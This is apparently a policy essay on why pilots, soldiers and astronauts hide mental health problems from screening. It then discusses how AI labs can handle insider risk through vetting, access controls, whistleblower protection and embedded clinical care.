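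That figure includes many pilots who had no symptoms to disclose. Of the 122 pilots who answered the question and whose scores indicated an anxiety disorder, 83 (68%) had kept symptoms from the examiner. Concealment was therefore most common in the group that examiners most need to identify. It is less clear whether anxiety led to the concealment, since hiding a problem from an examiner could also make someone anxious.

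In the previous year, 114 of the same pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist for psychological reasons, but only 21 had gone to an occupational doctor or an aviation medical examiner. When Percheron and colleagues asked whether pilots would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers, 659 said yes, 188 said no and 373 didn't answer. A promise on a questionnaire is easier to trust than one from an employer, but the answers still suggest that the threat to their careers matters more to most of these pilots than a general dislike of discussing their feelings.

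Pilots start hiding problems early in their careers. Pitts and Faulconer (2023), in *Flying Under the Radar*, surveyed student pilots at a large American university. About two-thirds had worried that seeking mental health care could affect their medical certification. Only about one student in ten responded, and the bias could be in either direction. Students with problems may have been more likely to respond because the topic interested them, or less likely because they distrusted any questionnaire about it.

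| Group | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian pilots | 3,765 | Withheld or misrepresented health information | 26.8% |
| US military pilots | 264 | Withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire | 42.5% |
| French airline pilots | 1,220 | Kept psychological symptoms from the examiner | 28.3% |
| US student pilots | 256 | Withheld mental health information | 29.3% |

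The surveys' questions differ too much to rank their results, but every survey found that at least a quarter of pilots had withheld information. The true shares could be higher, because the surveys rely on pilots admitting this.

Official records avoid that problem. Pitts and Faulconer describe a review of toxicology tests on American pilots involved in fatal accidents between 1993 and 2003. Nearly 10% had used psychotropic, heart or neurological medicines, and only 8% had accurately disclosed the drugs the tests detected. They also cite a 2007 government report on roughly 40,000 pilots, 8% of whom were receiving disability benefits for conditions that should have disqualified them from flying. Pilots in fatal accidents are not typical, and disability records cover only people who claimed benefits. But both checks confirm that some pilots misstate their health on official forms as well as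 in surveys.

### What soldiers report when nobody knows their names

Researchers can estimate concealment more directly by asking people the same questions with and without their names. American soldiers returning from a deployment must fill in a health form that goes into their medical record. In 2008, Army researchers led by Christopher Warner invited 2,500 members of a brigade leaving Iraq to answer the mental health questions again anonymously, and 1,712 did. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* gives the results:

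| | Named form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Concern about conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% |

If the anonymous answers are true, the named form identified about a third of the soldiers with depression or PTSD and about a quarter of those with suicidal thoughts.

The anonymous group was not a random sample, and soldiers with problems may have been more willing to join it, but that can't explain the whole gap. About 3,500 soldiers completed the named form, and roughly 147 of them reported depression or PTSD. Even if all 147 had joined the anonymous survey, they would have made up only 8.6% of it, well below the 12.1% it found.

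Soldiers hid symptoms because they worried about their careers and about what their superiors and friends would think. Many also believed a rumor that a bad result would delay their return home, which discouraged honest answers even though it was never official Army policy.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave questionnaires to 611 British service members in Iraq, alternating between a version that asked for names and one that didn't. They promised everyone that commanders would never see individual answers. Probable PTSD was more common on the anonymous forms (4.8%) than on the named ones (1.7%). Common problems such as anxiety and depression were also reported more often on the anonymous forms (22.9% compared with 18.1%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

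The PTSD result comes from groups of only 15 and 5 people. Still, the two studies together suggest that people mind less about giving their names when they don't expect their bosses to see the answers. Similarly, an experiment cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine found in 2019 that 843 adults were more reluctant to disclose a health risk when an employer or insurer might learn of it than when only health researchers would.

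Confidentiality doesn't remove stigma, however. On the anonymous British forms, 46.6% agreed they would be seen as weak if they sought help, compared with 34.2% on the named forms, so some people were evidently reluctant to admit even this fear under their own names. About 41% in each group thought seeking help would harm their career.

### What astronauts told NASA's reviewers in 2007

In February 2007, police arrested the astronaut Lisa Nowak on charges that included attempted kidnapping. NASA then asked eight outside experts, most of them government or military doctors, to review its health care for astronauts. The NASA Astronaut Health Care System Review Committee's *Report to the Administrator* (2007) draws on interviews with 14 astronauts, five relatives, all the behavioral health staff and some of the flight surgeons, the doctors who care for astronauts and judge whether they are fit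 to fly.

Nobody the committee interviewed knew of any astronaut who had ever sought behavioral health care for themselves. Friends might not know about a confidential visit, but the psychiatrists and psychologists would. Unless these clinicians were staying quiet to protect patients, astronauts apparently weren't seeking this care for themselves at all.

The committee found several reasons for this:

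- Many flight surgeons could open any astronaut's electronic medical record, including some who had little to do with that person's care or who knew the astronaut socially. The committee concluded that this clearly discouraged astronauts from seeking medical or behavioral care.
- Astronauts didn't know how NASA chose crews. They believed that a medical or psychological problem could easily cost them one of a shrinking number of flights.
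- Astronauts and staff feared that others would shun them if they identified a problem, whether their own or someone else's.

Secret selection criteria probably made the fear worse, because an astronaut who didn't know why a colleague had missed a flight could blame a visit to the psychologist, even if that wasn't the reason. Problems were also easy to hide. After selection, NASA gave routine psychological assessments only to astronauts assigned to long missions, and astronauts had to report an illness or a medicine only if they themselves thought it significant.

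Several senior flight surgeons said that they too had become less likely to report concerns about an astronaut's declining performance. They said they had warned astronaut managers about serious medical or behavioral problems, and were demoralized when the managers disregarded them. Reporting a colleague always has some downside for the person who does it, so it is worthwhile only if somebody is likely to act. Managers who ignore one warning may therefore not be told about later problems.

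The committee also heard of two occasions when astronauts were drunk before a flight and managers let them fly. An internal NASA investigation found no evidence that these incidents had happened or that anyone had dismissed flight surgeons' safety concerns, according to *House Panel Urges NASA for More Open Communication*.

NASA also ran an anonymous survey, which 118 of its 129 astronauts and flight surgeons answered. UPI's *NASA astronauts report good communications* (2008) reports that neither group feared retribution for raising safety concerns. The survey is better evidence of how common that fear was than the committee's interviews, because the interviewees were volunteers. But reporting a safety concern, such as a loose cable, is very different from admitting to depression, so the reported results don't contradict the finding that nobody knew of an astronaut using behavioral care.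 The chairman of the House science committee said the survey echoed a number of the reviewers' concerns, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Leaders Comment on NASA's Astronaut Health Care Survey Report* (2008).

### What NASA changed

By 2010, NASA had addressed 36 of the 39 recommendations from three reviews that followed Nowak's arrest, according to *NASA's Astronaut Corps* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2010). NASA wrote privacy rules for the behavioral health clinic, trained staff in them and sent every astronaut a brochure about patients' rights. It also added a 30-minute behavioral health assessment, covering sleep, workload, family and relations with colleagues, to each astronaut's annual medical exam.

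An annual appointment for everyone should reduce stigma, because seeing a psychiatrist no longer singles anyone out. But the psychiatrist also records whether the astronaut is qualified to fly, so an astronaut who answers honestly can still lose a mission. Other changes may have made astronauts more cautious. Each visit to the behavioral clinic now leaves an entry in the electronic record, although the details can be left out. Astronauts must also tell NASA about any care they get elsewhere between annual examinations, which rules out getting outside care without reporting it, as many French pilots do.

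These rules have a reasonable purpose. The reviewers had found that flight surgeons couldn't properly judge who was fit to fly because they couldn't see behavioral health information. The reviewers wanted both stricter privacy and better communication between clinicians, but those aims conflict whenever one of the clinicians can ground the patient.

The inspector general's auditors confirmed that NASA had written the new policies, but they didn't test whether the policies worked. It is still unclear whether astronauts became more willing to seek care.

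In NASA's 2025 evidence review, Dev and colleagues describe efforts to detect behavioral changes earlier "without requiring verbalization by crewmembers." They present this as a way for crews far from Earth to rely less on the ground. Such monitoring could also catch problems that a crew member doesn't notice or won't mention. But if the results affect who flies again, astronauts will have a reason to resist the monitoring or learn to appear well.

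Serious crises are hard to hide in a small spacecraft, so the lack of reported behavioral emergencies in space suggests that such crises are rare. It is much weaker evidence that milder problems are rare, because an astronaut could keep those quiet for six months.

### Security clearances

People with US security clearances often fear that they will lose their clearance, and with it their job, if they see a therapist. *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024), a fact sheet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, reports that nobody lost or was denied a clearance solely for seeking mental health care in the period the agency examined. The agency denied or revoked the clearances of 1,165 people who had psychological concerns, but all of them also had at least one other concern.

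The risk appears to be much smaller than people fear, and publishing figures like these is a sensible way to show them that. The agency has an interest in reassuring people, but it also makes the decision, so people who overestimate the risk need to hear the real figure from it.

People with security clearances must report inpatient treatment, court-ordered care and certain diagnoses to their security office. An investigator may then ask their clinician for an opinion, request medical records or arrange an independent evaluation. Nobody in this process loses a clearance merely for seeing a therapist, but the therapist could make a diagnosis that the person must report. Someone who dreads months of questions therefore has a reason to avoid therapy, even if they expect to keep their clearance.

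DCSA also tries to make it riskier to hide a problem. It sees getting treatment as a sign of good judgment, and it counts avoiding necessary care or withholding information as a security concern. This should encourage people to disclose a problem if they think they would be found out. It will do little for someone who expects to keep the problem secret, and it makes honesty harder for people who have already hidden something for years.

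### How false answers weaken a test

Concealment undermines screening even if the test is good. In the earlier example of a lab with 2,000 staff, 100 people were in serious distress, and the test flagged 80 of them. Now suppose half of the 100 answer falsely and the test clears them all. The test flags 40 of the 50 who answer honestly, half as many as before.

| | Everyone answers honestly | Half of those in distress answer falsely |
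|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Missed | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 46% | 30% |

The number of false alarms doesn't change, because healthy people have no problems to hide. The lab therefore investigates or interrupts as many healthy people as before but finds half as many who need help.

A better test would still miss people who hide their distress. If a test catches a share *s* of distressed people who answer honestly, and a share *h* of distressed people answer falsely, it catches *s*(1 − *h*) of them overall. If half of the 100 lied, a perfect test would find only 50, fewer than the 80 that the ordinary test finds when everyone is honest. If people in the lab hid distress as often as Warner's soldiers seem to have, the ordinary test would find about 28.

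Suppose the lab announces, between one survey and the next, that anyone flagged will lose access to sensitive work, and the total number flagged drops from 175 to 135. A manager who sees only the totals may conclude that staff are coping better, when the same number of people are in distress and 40 more of them are getting no help.

Hiding problems may then make people more afraid to disclose them. Someone who conceals depression for a year may come to the employer's attention only after a crisis, when removal from duty is much more likely. Colleagues see that person removed but don't hear about those who got help early and kept working, so they think coming forward is much riskier than it was for the people who did.

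### Germanwings and the argument for strict rules

In March 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Percheron and colleagues, drawing on the French investigation, report that he had been severely depressed for several weeks and had not told the airline. The crash is a strong argument against leniency toward people in dangerous jobs, because an employer who lets someone with depression keep flying may endanger passengers.

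*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that in 2015, pilots' unreported health problems contributed to 5% of fatal accidents in American general aviation, which excludes scheduled airlines. The estimate includes only cases that met strict criteria, so the real share is probably higher.

But these pilots had hidden their problems from a system that was already strict. European guidance makes depression grounds for suspending a pilot's medical certificate, but that rule could not keep the Germanwings copilot from flying when the airline didn't know he was ill. A harsher rule would have given him more reason to say nothing. Earlier scrutiny didn't keep him out either. According to Pitts and Faulconer, the American regulator at first refused him a medical certificate but later issued one.

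Many countries have tried to catch hidden illness by requiring doctors to report unfit pilots to the authorities. This can work when a doctor knows about the illness and the patient's job. But every pilot then knows that talking to any doctor could end their career. Under such a rule, some of the French pilots who saw a psychologist privately might see nobody.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two policies. Suppose 100 pilots have a serious mental health problem:

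- Under a strict policy, 20 come forward and lose their jobs, and 80 keep flying without treatment.
- Under a lenient policy, 70 come forward. About five of them lose their jobs, 65 fly while receiving treatment, and 30 fly without it.

The lenient policy has 50 fewer untreated pilots in the air but 65 more treated ones, so it is safer overall unless a treated pilot is more than about 77% as dangerous as an untreated one. For mild depression that responds to treatment, the lenient policy is probably much safer. For someone who is psychotic or actively suicidal, treatment may take weeks to reduce the danger, so immediate removal from duty makes sense even if it discourages a few others from coming forward.

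The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many more people a lenient policy would bring forward. If leniency raised the number who came forward only from 20 to 25, there would be 75 untreated pilots and about 23 treated ones flying. The lenient policy would then be safer only if treatment removed more than about three-quarters of the danger. An employer that promises leniency but doesn't win people's trust could therefore be less safe than one that makes no such promise.

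The Germanwings case applies to only a few jobs at an AI lab. Most researchers couldn't do comparable harm in a few minutes, however ill they were, so a lab has less reason than an airline does to remove someone at the first sign of trouble. The argument for strictness is stronger for people who can copy model weights or disable safety controls without anyone else's approval.

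## How insider risk arises in AI labs and what reduces it

Even if everyone at a lab answered every question honestly, someone could leak a secret by accident, steal one for a new employer or hand one over under threat. Because these causes differ so much, a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### Mistakes, theft, coercion and whistleblowing

Staff can cause security lapses through carelessness, without meaning any harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model earlier than planned. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. Testing staff for loyalty would not have prevented the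 two March leaks, because nobody intended them.

Some insiders steal secrets, perhaps to start a company or to impress a new employer. Others act for a foreign state or a criminal gang that has recruited or threatened them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for managers of nuclear sites, describes a 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland. The vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the robbers kidnapped both managers' families. They left with £26 million.

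Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. A researcher whose relatives receive threats may fear the same suspicion, so a lab needs a way for staff to report threats without becoming suspects.

A lab shouldn't count whistleblowers as an insider risk. They report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, which may embarrass the lab but can also protect the public.

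### The critical-path model

Employees who turn against an organization have often been in trouble for some time. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or friends in a hostile group.
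2. Stressors, such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behavior that other people can see, such as security violations or arguments with colleagues.
4. A poor response from the organization, which may ignore the problem or handle it so harshly that it makes things worse.

One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave a huge store of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. She had a long history of psychological problems and bullying, and had struggled in the Army. She had also posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to counseling about her performance. The Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but let her keep her access to classified files.

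Shaw and Sellers support the model with figures from several older studies:

| What came before the act | Whom the figure describes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with alcohol | 24 convicted American spies | 83% |
| A bad event at work | Insiders who went on to contact a foreign government | 78% |
| Behavior that had worried the employer | Offenders in a study of attacks on computer systems | 80% |
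| Serious earlier violations, such as arrests for violence or fraud | Insiders who attacked critical infrastructure systems | 30% |
| Dismissal | Incidents of sabotage against such systems | Over 80% |

All of these figures describe people who did harm and got caught. To predict harm from them, a lab would also need to know how common the same experiences are among loyal staff, which Shaw and Sellers don't report.

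In the earlier example, two of a lab's 2,000 staff will betray it, so a person picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being a future traitor. Suppose 78% of traitors have had a bad event at work, but so have 40% of loyal staff. Someone who has had such an event then has about a 0.2% chance of being a future traitor. If someone shows all four elements, each of them is twice as common among traitors as among loyal staff, and the elements are unrelated, the chance is still only 1.6%. In practice the elements are related, since heavy drinking can lead to a bad review, so the real chance is probably lower.

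A lab will usually learn more about insider risk from how people handle its secrets than from their private lives. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Russia, hacked into his supervisor's computer. Very few loyal employees do that, whereas many drink too much or get divorced.

Shaw and Sellers accept that the ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established". They recommend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to the security team's attention and for deciding which cases to investigate first, and both uses are reasonable. They also suggest scoring people's total risk by adding up points for each factor. Scoring a whole workforce this way would be much harder to justify, especially because the predispositions include anxiety and depression, which would give staff another reason to avoid therapy.

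The model also can't explain every insider act. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but a well-adjusted bank manager may open a vault to save his family.

The fourth element is probably the most useful, because the lab controls its own response. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company and blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but a lab loses nothing by being polite to people it dismisses, as long as it cuts off their access at once.

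### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially likely to believe that betrayal happens only in other organizations. Bunn and Sagan had intelligence agencies and nuclear organizations in mind, but the description also fits frontier AI labs.

Their most disturbing example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody removed him:

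- Removing an officer took a great deal of time and paperwork, and the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists.
- Every formal evaluation he received was positive, although he was very bad at his job. The Army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved.
- He was about to transfer, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by doing nothing.
- Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his political statements would look discriminatory.
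- Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a foreign terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring them.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in a lab. A manager who is tired of a difficult researcher might write a friendly review and let another team take him. If the teams are in different compartments, his new manager may find it hard to learn what went wrong.

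Too many warnings can be as harmful as too few. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Software that flags dozens of innocent researchers every week could have the same effect on a lab's security team.

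Security staff can be a threat themselves. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. The people labs are hiring to watch their colleagues will need to work under at least the same controls as everyone else.

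Bunn and Sagan chose bad failures, so their examples can't show how often an ignored warning leads to harm. They cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried their supervisors or coworkers beforehand. Nobody knows how many other employees caused just as much worry and never did anything wrong. The cases are better evidence of how controls break down, and most of the causes, such as friendly reviews and broken cameras, are ordinary enough to fix.

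### What the AI cases have in common

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

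In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), and he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

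Ding, a former Google engineer, received a prison sentence of one day less than a year for stealing AI trade secrets and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

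Money and a job move played a part in Ding's case, and nothing in these accounts suggests he was in distress. Screening him in 2019 could not have revealed job talks that began three years later. A search when he left would also have come late, because he had started uploading files about 19 months earlier.

The case of Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers at Elon Musk's company xAI, is less settled. In August 2025, xAI sued him, accusing him of stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. The complaint, summarized in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), alleges that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

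That account comes from xAI. OpenAI has said that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026). A separate xAI lawsuit accused OpenAI of poaching staff to get confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI but no misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She dismissed a revised version for good in June, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither ruling settled whether Li took anything.

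If xAI's account is right, a job move was central to Li's case too. He may have wanted more money, but he wasn't short of it. Many of his peers are also rich. About 600 current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each. So debt is unlikely to be a common motive among senior researchers, although sudden wealth makes it easier to quit.

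In the most recent case, an OpenAI engineer was accused in October 2026 of bugging a meeting room. It is too early to say what the motive was.

Distress appears in older spy cases. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. But Ding and Li seem to have been motivated more by ambition than despair. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and a defendant's private troubles may never come up in court. Still, these cases suggest that a lab that watches only its unhappy staff could miss an engineer who seems happy and plans to start a business.

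### Whether better treatment prevents incidents

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute think employers rely too much on rules and surveillance. They study perceived organizational support, which is employees' belief that their organization values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

The main evidence comes from *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), which reports a survey of organizations reached through a group of people who run insider-risk programs. The survey combined an established set of questions about support with new questions about computer misuse, based on the institute's records of past incidents. Organizations whose staff felt better supported had less misbehavior.

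This correlation doesn't show that support prevents misbehavior. An organization may tighten its rules after a theft, which would leave staff feeling less supported. Competent managers may both treat people well and run secure systems. And if the same person answered the questions about support and about incidents, an optimist would tend to report high support and few incidents.

The study was also small. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* says the work was based on three insider incidents and "an exploratory survey". A later article from the same research program, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, nevertheless calls the wider literature convincing enough for employers to act on now. That seems right if the aim is to improve staff satisfaction and retention, since many studies outside security link support to both. There is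 much less evidence that support reduces theft. It might well have helped with the angry former executive, but it seems unlikely to have stopped Ding from wanting his own company.

The article also reports a follow-up survey in which people who run these programs worried that heavy controls could damage trust, slow work and drive away valued staff. These are worries, not measured effects, but people who run the controls have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

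The article suggests pairing each control with a measure that makes it fairer. For example, a lab that punishes rule-breaking could also offer a confidential way to contest the punishment, and its investigators could look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. These measures are worth having even if they never prevent a theft, because most of the people a lab investigates will be innocent.

### Screening by personality or nationality

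Some proposals would deny certain kinds of people any access to secrets. Personality screening has some support, since Shaw and Sellers report that narcissistic, psychopathic and avoidant traits have been prominent in espionage cases. But applicants can hide these traits in an interview, and most people who have them never betray anyone. Confident people might also be wrongly rated as narcissistic on a personality test, and labs tend to hire confident people.

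Restricting foreign staff is a more immediate possibility. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether.

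Supporters of such restrictions can point out that some governments pressure their citizens abroad or those citizens' relatives at home. China also recruits researchers through government talent programs, and Ding applied to one.

The assassination of Indira Gandhi is the hardest case for the view that a person's background should never count. In 1984, after she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused to single out one community, and two of those guards killed her. Bunn and Sagan treat her decision as a serious mistake.

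A lab has much less need to guess who is loyal than someone choosing a bodyguard does, because it can apply the two-person rule to its model weights, regardless of anyone's nationality. A bodyguard stands beside the person he protects, carrying a loaded gun, and nobody has time to review his decision to fire it.

A ban would also exclude many of the researchers whom the labs most want, and some would go to competitors in China. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. That figure includes American citizens, so a rule based on citizenship would affect fewer people.

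Past cases are a poor guide to how much safer a ban would make a lab. Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, were both Americans. Their cases show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but not that foreigners are safer, because jobs like theirs are generally open only to citizens. The AI cases, on the other hand, could overstate the risk from Chinese researchers. In 2025, the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators look harder at Chinese researchers, they will find more thefts among them even if other people steal just as often.

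Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to a person's access. Most foreign employees would need only basic checks. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the closest scrutiny.

This is much better than a ban, but it wouldn't be neutral in practice. A researcher who visits her parents in Beijing every year has more foreign contacts than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio. It would be fairer to apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, and to treat an ordinary family visit as something to discuss rather than a reason to remove someone.

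When an employer in California hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, state law gives that person the right to request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told the Senate that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't show a counterintelligence report to the candidate.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with personnel vetting among the support that agencies may offer AI companies. But a researcher who can't see the government's information can't correct it if it confuses her with someone else.

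### Controls that apply to everyone

A great advantage of access controls is that they don't depend on guessing anyone's motives. A system that blocks uploads to personal accounts stops a thief, an employee who wants to finish a document at home, and someone acting under threat. It might have stopped Ding in his first week of copying files.

Labs disclose more about such technical controls than about how they vet people. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes one system that lets computers run only approved programs and another that limits how fast data can leave the company's network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that AI companies are generally vague about what extra protection their riskiest models would get. They are vaguer still about personnel. It is unclear whether the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, covers the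 vetting or monitoring of staff.

No single control is enough. A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights, but 2,000 pages of documents are tiny by comparison and would easily get through. A rule that two people must act together fails if both are dishonest or under threat, and about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved more than one insider. They recommend using several layers of protection and asking creative people to look for ways around them.

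Even perfect access controls can't stop people from remembering what they know. Konduparty reports that when Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case, she noted that employers routinely ask job candidates about their previous work. Clear instructions to departing staff would make them less likely to reveal a secret by mistake. Beyond that, the lab's best protection may be to give people good reasons to stay, which is a stronger argument for treating them well than the survey evidence on theft.

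### Protecting whistleblowers

Software that detects file theft can also flag a researcher who sends evidence to a regulator. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist or reports a danger that breaks no law.

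California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report some kinds of dangerous conduct, even if the conduct is legal. Frontier AI developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem would have to rely on more general laws.

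It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished someone for leaking information or for raising concerns. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers is one example, and in June 2026 another former xAI engineer alleged that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok. Even well-known cases remain in dispute. Shaw and Sellers count the disclosures by Manning and by Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance programs, as hostile acts, but many people consider both whistleblowers.

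A lab can avoid some of these disputes by telling staff in advance exactly what they may report and to whom, and by forbidding its security team to search for the source of a protected report. This also helps security, because an employee who believes the official channel is a trap has more reason to take a whole folder of documents to the press, including secrets unrelated to the complaint.

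## How to combine security with care that people will use

Staff won't use an official channel, whether to a regulator or a psychologist, if they suspect that what they say will be used against them. Armed forces, airlines and space agencies have tried several ways to earn enough trust that people come forward. The best outcome data are on clinicians who work inside military units. The evidence for support from fellow pilots, private talks for astronauts and looser medical rules is still mostly expert opinion.

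### Clinicians inside military units

An "embedded" psychologist belongs to a military unit or works alongside it, instead of seeing patients at the base hospital. All the US military services use some version of this, according to *Leveraging non-specialty personnel for mental health support in large-scale combat operations*. The hope is that people will be more willing to see someone who is nearby, keeps the same hours and understands their work.

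The most informative test took place at Fort Carson, an Army base in Colorado. One brigade got its own team of clinicians when it came home from Iraq in 2009, while another relied on the standard service for its first six months back. U.S. Army Public Health Command's *Program Consultation (PROCON) Part I* (2010) reports that over those six months, the brigade with its own team had 73% fewer psychiatric admissions and 58% fewer incidents such as suicide attempts, spouse abuse and failed drug tests.

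The brigade without a team may have come home in worse shape, since it had spent 15 months in Iraq rather than 12 and had lost more soldiers. A later comparison, with the brigades' roles reversed, helps a little with this problem. After seven months with a team, the second brigade had 44 soldiers who couldn't deploy for psychological reasons, compared with 115 in the first brigade before its own last deployment, when it had standard care. The teams probably did some good, although the evaluators couldn't rule out other causes.

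Fort Carson didn't offer confidential care, however. Clinicians briefed unit leaders for at least two hours a week, sometimes about particular soldiers. One person told the evaluators, "We work for commanders as much as we work for Soldiers." The study is good evidence for care that is close and quick, but it can't show how many soldiers avoided care because their commanders would hear about it.

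Other military figures are weaker evidence. Military Times' *Embedded mental health providers making a difference for troops, officials say* (2018) reports that the Army's surgeon general credited embedded care with a 41% fall in the rate of psychiatric admissions, but she gave no comparison group. The submarine force adopted embedded care because mental health diagnoses caused 30% of its personnel losses, according to Military Health System's *Dolphin Docs*. Crews based in Norfolk lost 22 sailors for mental health reasons in one year and 14 in the next, after a trial program began (HeraldNet's *Navy submarine force increases stress-management services*). With numbers that small, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in four.

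Clinicians also need some distance from the unit. *Warriors versus experts* (DiBenigno, 2016) draws on 30 months of fieldwork on conflict between Army commanders and clinicians. MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* describes DiBenigno's results from four clinics at one post. In two clinics, clinicians worked close to the brigade but rarely got to know its commanders, who followed their recommendations 18% of the time. In the other two, each clinician served particular units but was based among fellow clinicians, and commanders followed 90% of recommendations.

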